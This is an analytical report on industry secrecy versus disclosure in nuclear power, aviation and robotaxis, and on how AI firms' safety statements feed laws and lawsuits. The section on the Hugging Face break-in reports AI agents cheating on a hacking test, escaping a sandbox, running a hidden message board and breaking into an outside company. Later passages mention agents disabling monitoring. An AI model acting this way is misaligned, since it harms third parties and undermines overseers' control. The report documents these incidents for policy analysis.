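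This looks like a double standard and may be one, but a universal jailbreak of a less capable model could be less dangerous than a narrow jailbreak of a more capable one, which the severity scale accounts for. Officials may also have learned from June that a recall was too blunt a response, in which case OpenAI benefited because its case came second. To separate these explanations, an investigator would need to know when officials heard about each jailbreak, what the finders showed them, and how far each model's abilities exceeded its rivals' at the time.

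## Openness and secrecy in nuclear power, aviation and driverless cars

Nuclear operators, airlines and makers of driverless cars have shared a reputation with others in their industry for much longer than AI developers have. Some hid their faults and others disclosed them, and in several cases pollsters had asked about public confidence beforehand.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, played down the accident on the first day despite substantial evidence that it was serious, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. William Scranton, the state's lieutenant governor, complained to reporters that the company had given "you and us conflicting information", Time reported.

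Later that week the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, made the opposite mistake. Its staff made a scientific error and warned of a dangerous hydrogen bubble inside the reactor, and the agency was slow to confirm that there was no such danger. Officials also told several potential sources not to talk to the press, which reduced confusion but made it harder for reporters to check accounts against each other.

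The commission found no systematic cover-up and mostly blamed confusion and poor preparation. But Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, found that consistent majorities of the public accused Metropolitan Edison of concealing the danger.

| Date | Supporters' lead over opponents, in points |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 |
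| Shortly after | 1 |
| August 1979 | 19 |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 |

Support fell a second time when the President's Commission published its report, which criticised both the industry and the NRC. This frank inquiry seems to have revived opposition for a while, perhaps by putting the accident back in the news.

People's views of safety changed much less. The share who thought nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe was 64% in October 1978 and 67% the week after the accident. But Gallup found that 66% wanted to cut back nuclear operations until stricter rules were in place, up from 40% in 1976. That share fell to 55% by 1980. Many Americans apparently still thought the technology could be safe but no longer wanted to leave it to the existing companies and rules.

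The accident's long-term effect is harder to judge. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a firm that polls for the nuclear industry, argues that support for new plants did not drop until three years after the accident, when the energy crisis had faded. The Harris figures show an immediate drop as well, but Bisconti may be right that later opposition had other causes.

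### Secret grades for nuclear plants

The President's Commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in detail for a 2011 report, hoping oil companies could copy it.

At that time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Many of the inspectors were on loan from other utilities. INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5, and once a year its president revealed all the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO congratulated only the plants that had earned a 1.

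INPO kept the grades from the public but let the industry's mutual insurer read them at its office. The insurer charged highly rated sites lower premiums and required its customers to belong to INPO or find equivalent oversight. This pressure kept senior managers attentive. Claims Journal (2010) reported that Michael Morris, who ran a utility with dozens of power plants, said he always knew how his two reactors were doing but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

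INPO also warned the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. From 1984 its inspectors reported failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The NRC shut the plant down, and an INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to close plants temporarily or delay opening them.

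American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the three decades after INPO's founding. The BP commission gave INPO part of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and there was no comparable group of plants outside INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned its impartiality because the industry funds it.

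This is fairly good evidence that companies can improve safety by being open with each other and not with the public, but several conditions helped. Most utilities had local monopolies at the time, so an executive could admit a problem to the others without helping them take his customers. Their plants were also similar enough to compare, and the NRC could close a plant whose operator ignored advice. AI developers compete for the same customers, and their best safety methods may be trade secrets. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but this puts much less pressure on a weak company than grading it in front of its peers would.

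Openness within the industry also did little for public confidence. Gallup found that 60% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in April 1979 and 73% in June 1986, two months after the explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. INPO's grades could not reassure the public because the public never saw them. However, Americans could read the findings that the NRC published from its own inspections of the same plants.

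### TEPCO's inspection records

In 2000, a former General Electric inspector told the Japanese government that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified inspection records, but the regulator did not tell the public for two years. According to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*, the regulator could not confirm the first allegations, reportedly because TEPCO had destroyed the records and repaired the equipment. *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis* cites a newspaper report that the ministry had conspired with TEPCO to hide the information.

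The regulator announced on 29 August 2002 that TEPCO had falsified safety reports. The company's president, Nobuya Minami, admitted to 29 falsified reports over 15 years and resigned along with several other executives, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*. The anti-nuclear newsletter Nuke Info Tokyo reported in *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* that TEPCO had tried to hide cracks in the steel structures around the cores of 13 of its 17 reactors.

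The regulator judged that the cracks posed no immediate danger, but concealing them was very expensive for TEPCO, which had to shut all 17 reactors for inspection. Investigators also found that staff had faked a leak test on a reactor at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. That reactor faced a one-year suspension, and TEPCO expected local anger to delay two new reactors at the plant by at least a year, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* (2002).

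In September 2002, Fukushima and Niigata prefectures withdrew their consent for TEPCO to use a new fuel containing plutonium, a sign of lost confidence. In one respect this is better evidence than a poll, because the decision had immediate consequences for the company.

TEPCO promised to be more transparent, but a government-ordered review of old records later found that staff had faked the operation of an emergency cooling pump during an inspection in 1992. AP reported that the company was likely to escape punishment because the legal time limit had passed.

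The most important information TEPCO held back was a 2008 estimate by its engineers that tsunami waves of more than 15 metres could strike Fukushima Daiichi, far higher than the plant could withstand. TEPCO gave the regulator that estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. The company then avoided the word "meltdown" for about two months, and a 2016 investigation found that its president had told staff not to use it.

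The company's record made people more suspicious of its confusing reports during the disaster, according to Eco-Business' *Power company failed to maintain safety checks*. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Japanese who wanted to rely less on nuclear power rose from 44% in spring 2011 to 70% a year later. The meltdowns alone could explain most of that increase. In 2012, the government replaced the regulator with a more independent one.

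### Confidential reports in aviation

Airlines have an unusually strong reason to care about each other's accidents, because frightened passengers may stop flying altogether. According to the BP commission, only 20% of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s, when there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 there were four or five a year, although airlines were making at least ten times as many flights.

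In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA, and that failure led to one of aviation's best-known safety programmes.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report such incidents in 1975. Few did, because the FAA could punish them. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. NASA removes identifying details from each report. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

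NASA then publishes many of the reports in a database that anyone can search. The public learns about a hazard but not which pilot or airline was involved. INPO also removed the plant's name when it shared lessons, but posted them only on a private site. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for jailbreaks would work much like NASA's system.

Airlines also mostly avoid competing on safety. Few advertise that they crash less than their rivals, since this would remind passengers of the risk. This norm makes disclosure less risky for an airline, because one that admits a near miss need not expect a competitor to advertise the fact. Since the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA have analysed safety data together, and they credit this work with helping to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 83% in ten years. Better aircraft and equipment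 also contributed.

AI developers would find the norm harder to adopt, because Anthropic already uses safety as a selling point.

Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Using data the FAA had before the collision, investigators found that airliners and helicopters had come dangerously close to each other there more than 15,000 times since October 2021.

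### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. The company added software called MCAS, which relied on a single external sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed, believing the software would operate only in rare high-speed conditions.

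Boeing then expanded MCAS to work at low speeds too. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of this and misled the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud. Boeing had a motive to keep training short because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training.

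In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots, who had never heard of the software, could not stop it from pushing the nose down, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing described MCAS to airlines within two weeks. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The public did not learn of that estimate for a year. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

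Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing estimated the direct cost at more than $20 billion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in December 2020, after hearing about the plane's problems, 57% of Americans said they were unlikely to fly on one, and 45% said they would still be unlikely to once it had been back in service for six months. Airlines were more forgiving. Southwest ordered 100 more in March 2021, partly because switching to another manufacturer would have been slow and expensive.

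The crashes also damaged the FAA's reputation. China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did, and European regulators insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. In 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that control the aircraft without the pilot's input.

The BP commission praised the FAA's practice of letting Boeing engineers approve technical work on its behalf as a good example of government and industry sharing experts. Nine years later, a congressional investigation of the 737 MAX found that some of these engineers had not told the FAA about safety concerns. The arrangement gives a regulator expertise it could not otherwise afford, but it works badly if the experts fear their employer more than the regulator. Governments that rely on AI developers' staff to explain their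 models face the same problem.

### Cruise's account of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

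Reporters initially blamed the taxi and did not mention the other driver. Cruise showed reporters a video that proved this account wrong, but the clip ended before the taxi dragged the pedestrian. An engineering firm later concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too but, if alert, would not have driven on afterwards. Cruise had therefore publicised only the part of the accident that its car handled about as well as a person would have.

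Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents. More than 100 employees knew that a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian before the company briefed officials the day after the crash. Staff planned to show the officials a complete video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Cruise also continued to give reporters an incomplete account of the crash. Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) quotes a spokesman's message that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

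Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. It had not interviewed the regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM and that its report revealed almost nothing about GM's own discussions. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise had sent the regulator the full video, but its written report omitted the dragging, and it did not correct the omission ten days later.

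California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise stopped its service nationwide, recalled its cars and lost its chief executive. The criminal fine was only $500,000, so nearly all the damage came from losing the right to operate. AI developers in most places do not need a permit to release a model, so a similar omission might harm them less.

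In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis, after investing more than $10 billion since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM (2024) blamed growing competition and the time and money the business would need, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. People often blame the cover-up instead, and GM had an obvious reason to prefer its own explanation. That explanation is still plausible, because every American carmaker except Tesla had given up on robotaxis by then, as Mathews (2024) pointed out in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*. The scandal probably set Cruise back a year while its rival Waymo kept expanding, and may have brought forward a decision that GM would have reached anyway.

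### Waymo's published record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, publishes data comparing its crashes with those of human drivers. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in 2025 that she thought society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were transparent about safety (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer serious crashes (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). But the company kept having trouble in particular situations.

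| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Waymo recalls about 3,000 cars that could pass stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | It pauses freeway rides after cars drive into construction zones |
| June 2026 | It recalls nearly 3,900 cars over the same problem |
| July 2026 | It returns to freeways |
| 5 November 2026 | Three cars enter a closed construction zone near Burlingame |
| 6 November 2026 | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic |
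| 11 November 2026 | California's DMV bars Waymo from freeways |

The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had tried to correct the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states too. Waymo had also said that a software update fixed the fault involving school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least five more violations afterwards, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

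An excellent average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a driverless car has 80% fewer crashes than a person on 99.9% of its miles, but ten times as many on the remaining 0.1%, which are near construction sites. Overall it still has about 79% fewer crashes, so a regulator who looked only at the average would barely notice the problem. Similarly, if an AI model resists nearly every jailbreak in a test but fails badly against one kind, its average score can hide that failure.

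Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found in February that 71% of Americans would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among those who had done so, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. In the autumn, a more encouraging Cox Automotive survey found that 55% were open to using robotaxis, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. However, 18% of Cox's respondents had used one, compared with 5% of Pew's, so the samples probably differ. In November, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of any country in the study.

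Experience seems to reassure people more than statistics do. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reported that 83% of riders in the Cox survey said a ride had improved their opinion. People who choose to take a robotaxi are probably more inclined to like it, and none of these polls tested whether people had seen Waymo's data. But the public does want companies to disclose accidents. In a poll of three Texas cities by a group campaigning for stricter rules, at least 80% wanted companies to report every collision to the government, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Poll*.

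### Whether the cover-up costs more than the accident

TEPCO's case best supports the common saying that a cover-up does more harm than the accident. The cracks it hid were apparently harmless, so nearly all of the damage to the company came from hiding them. Cruise's case supports the saying less well. The DMV suspended its permit for two main reasons, that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety, so Cruise might have lost the permit even if it had been honest. With the 737 MAX, the damage from secrecy can't be separated from the damage from the crashes, because pilots who had known about MCAS might have saved their passengers. Secrecy is most dangerous when it keeps information from people who need it to prevent an accident.

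These cases are also a biased sample, because successful cover-ups do not become scandals. Suppose 100 companies each hide a fault that would have cost $10 million to disclose, and five of them get caught and lose $100 million each. The public sees only those five, which each lost ten times what disclosure would have cost. But the 100 companies together lost $500 million, half the $1 billion they would have lost if all of them had disclosed.

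Japan's review of old records shows that serious accidents can stay hidden for years. In March 2007 the utility Hokuriku Electric admitted that control rods had slipped out of a reactor during an inspection in 1999 and started an uncontrolled nuclear reaction. TEPCO admitted that it had concealed a similar accident from 1978 for almost 29 years. Neither company disclosed its accident until the government ordered utilities to search their records. Outsiders, such as the inspector who reported TEPCO and the agency that told the DMV about Cruise, were also responsible for most of the other disclosures.

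Openness does not always protect confidence either. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber stopped its tests at once, and the police released video of the crash within days. In surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. There was no similar rise after the Cruise scandal, with AAA's figure at 68% in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024. The public as a whole seems to have reacted more to a death than to an incomplete account of an injury, though other news could have affected both results.

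Regulators may care more about candour, since they have to rely on what companies tell them. California took away Cruise's whole driverless permit but let Waymo continue on city streets. The state might have been rewarding Waymo's openness. It might also have been responding to the harm done, because Cruise's car had badly injured someone and Waymo's freeway incidents in November had injured nobody.

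## How safety statements enter laws, lawsuits and government deals

AI developers began publishing safety frameworks and system cards before any law required it. Since 2025, legislators have made several of these practices mandatory, and state attorneys general and campaign groups have quoted the companies' own statements in court.

### From company practice to legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. In the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but it made them compulsory because not all developers reported consistently. Developers must publish and follow a framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26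 computing operations. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, which they can do in its system card.

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. Under SB 53, California can now fine it up to $1 million per violation, though only the attorney general can bring the case. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog called the Midas Project soon accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a model with high cybersecurity risk without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work alone for long periods. The law lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

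California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its safety framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The maximum penalty is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A state Assembly committee analysis lists the good-faith exemption and the reduction of the maximum penalty from $10 million among the changes that narrowed the bill.

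New York's RAISE Act was stricter before it was amended. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill was too broad and unspecific, so she agreed on changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version closely follows California's law but gives New York's Department of Financial Services wide powers to write further rules.

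The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show compliance. The code's safety chapter calls for risk thresholds, tests and safeguards much like those in the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and show that it does in some other way.

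| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Send to regulators and follow |
| Report on each new model | Public | Public | Sent to regulators |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
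| Outside evaluation | Disclose how far it was used | Disclose how far it was used | Required, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Economists' models of pre-emption suggest that voluntary action can prevent a law. In California, companies' voluntary safety frameworks instead supplied the contents of one, SB 53. The frameworks may still have delayed stricter rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and clarified developers' liability. SB 53 was the compromise that followed. But Newsom attributed the veto to the danger to innovation,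 so there is little sign that the voluntary frameworks caused it.

Accidents moved Newsom further than published frameworks had. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, he asked for proposals that included several ideas from the bill he had vetoed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His panel's recommendations, released on 18 November, include compulsory independent testing, a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. Rif Saurous of METR had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.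 Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The federal government may block state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, called it outrageous to block state rules while passing no federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

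### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an intruder had got into its systems. It suspected an AI agent but did not yet know whose, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own and had escaped from what it called a "tightly controlled digital testing ground", DW reported. Other AI executives pressed OpenAI for details. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions while the company investigated, but OpenAI promised a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

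OpenAI published the report on 26 August with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Two months before the break-in, the trouble had started in Artifactory, a service that let the models install software packages.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for others in Artifactory, which becomes an unauthorised message board |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through Artifactory |
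| Late May | An internal team notices some of this activity |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | Artifactory is back in service, and agents get online and restart the message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents use exposed passwords and unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI alert leads staff to the agents, and they make the connection to Hugging Face |

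The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading program also checked how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score. Some recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised, and a few refused to join in.

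OpenAI also admitted that it had not run its usual monitors on these tests. It said its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It called the incident a "warning shot", paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about the break-in after Hugging Face announced it. It had more choice about disclosing, in its August report, the warning signs its staff had seen in May, because Hugging Face could not have known about them. Axios covered the admission the same day under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

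Anthropic reported its first three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI came forward, without waiting for a victim to complain. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation, whereas some of OpenAI's agents knew they were attacking a real company. Anthropic's disclosure was therefore less alarming, and it came when OpenAI was already getting most of the attention. News reports in October described further episodes, including a false tip that one of Anthropic's models gave the Philadelphia police.

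### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. He already had unusual authority over the company because he had signed a binding agreement that included security commitments when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety of each model.

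California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older kinds of law. One bans unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state stop a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers a whole community. The complaint does not rest on SB 53, which defines a critical incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic damage, because the break-in caused none of these.

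Courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they let a party's opponent use that party's own words against it. OpenAI's statements about safety therefore gave the state much usable evidence.

| What OpenAI had disclosed | How the state uses it |
|---|---|
| Years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks | The attack was foreseeable |
| Early signs that agents had escaped | OpenAI ignored or missed them |
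| Weaker safeguards in internal tests than in its products | OpenAI knowingly left out protections |
| More than 80 losses of control, reported to Bonta's office | The break-in was not an isolated accident |
| An October report that agents had disabled monitoring, and November research on supervising stronger models | The danger is continuing |

The last row comes from the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The figure of 80 shows how a confidential admission can become a slogan. Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI had reported the incidents itself and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

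The claim that OpenAI misled people depends on its reassurances rather than its admissions. OpenAI had told the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under close watch. If it had instead said that it removed safeguards during tests and that its containment might fail, Bonta would have a weaker case for deception, though perhaps a stronger one for nuisance. He also accuses the company of disclosing too little. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In September OpenAI had promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

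The two sides also disagree about which company alerted the other. Bonta says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its August account that its own monitoring caught the activity and that it then notified Hugging Face. Readers can't resolve this from either document, but internal records should settle it if the case goes to trial.

The state wants a court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control once each against the two OpenAI entities, their combined penalty could reach $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a violation, and with a million customers the penalty could reach $2.5 billion per defendant. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either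 sum.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta did not also sue Anthropic. Anthropic's candour may have helped it avoid a lawsuit, but its July incidents were also far smaller, and it had no restructuring agreement with him. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

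### Executives' warnings and claims that a product is safe

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five developers from building more advanced models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites AI executives' own warnings as evidence of the danger. The plaintiffs write that the defendants are "not wrong", and they quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's phrase "civilization destruction".

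Within days, the plaintiffs also quoted the warning about uninsurable catastrophes in Anthropic's share-sale filing. Securities law punishes companies that leave out important risks, so Anthropic had good reason to include it. A developer preparing to sell shares may therefore have to choose between disclosing such risks, which campaigners could cite in a lawsuit, and omitting them, which could lead investors to sue.

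The quotations are weaker evidence than they look. Altman made that remark before he helped found OpenAI, and Amodei's figure also implies a 75% chance that things go well. A forecast of danger alone does not prove that a company is now breaking the law. To sue under this California law, a private party must also have lost money or property. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. A judge may still think that legislators should decide whether to freeze a whole industry.

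Consumer-protection cases use the opposite kind of statement, a company's claim that its product is safe. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports. The state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September it also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request is still pending, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI defended itself with another safety statement, pointing to its voluntary pause in training.

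A specific safety claim carries more legal risk than a vague one. A court can check logs to see whether monitors ran on every test, as a company claimed, but "we take safety seriously" is hard to disprove. This is unfortunate because specific claims are the ones outsiders can check. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* similarly argued that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring some statements and exempting honest mistakes. But other laws still apply, including California's unfair-competition law, which can cover a misleading claim that a company sincerely believed.

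### Why liability discourages records

The same fear can stop a company from looking for problems, since plaintiffs can demand any records it makes. Suppose a developer suspects that its logs contain evidence of an old break-in. Finding the fault that allowed it would save the developer $5 million in future losses, but the record would add $8 million to the expected cost of lawsuits. A developer that cared only about money would not search the logs. If the law stopped plaintiffs from using the review itself, and the added cost fell to $2 million, it would search them.

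SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but the attorney general, who is the one who can sue, can still see them. The exemption covers only reports that the law provides for, so it doesn't clearly protect a company that volunteers a report of a less serious incident.

Aviation and medicine offer better models. NASA's reporting system works because pilots report their mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them. A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals send analyses of errors to safety organisations, and generally keeps those analyses out of court while leaving the patient's medical record available. A similar system for AI could protect a developer's analysis of an incident while leaving the original logs available to victims. It should deny protection to developers that fail to tell victims promptly, or developers would use the system to hide their mistakes.

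Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies could have produced the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Legislators might therefore do better to reward developers for keeping records than to conceal those records. California took a small step in that direction in September 2026 with two laws on AI auditors. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce their liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years.

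### Slowing down together and antitrust law

Public calls for restraint created a different legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' support that month for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

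American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, but a company may slow down on its own, even if it hopes others will follow. The subscribers therefore need evidence of an agreement. Public endorsements of the same idea by several chief executives are weak evidence, since each could have had their own reasons. Private messages about who would pause and for how long would be much stronger.

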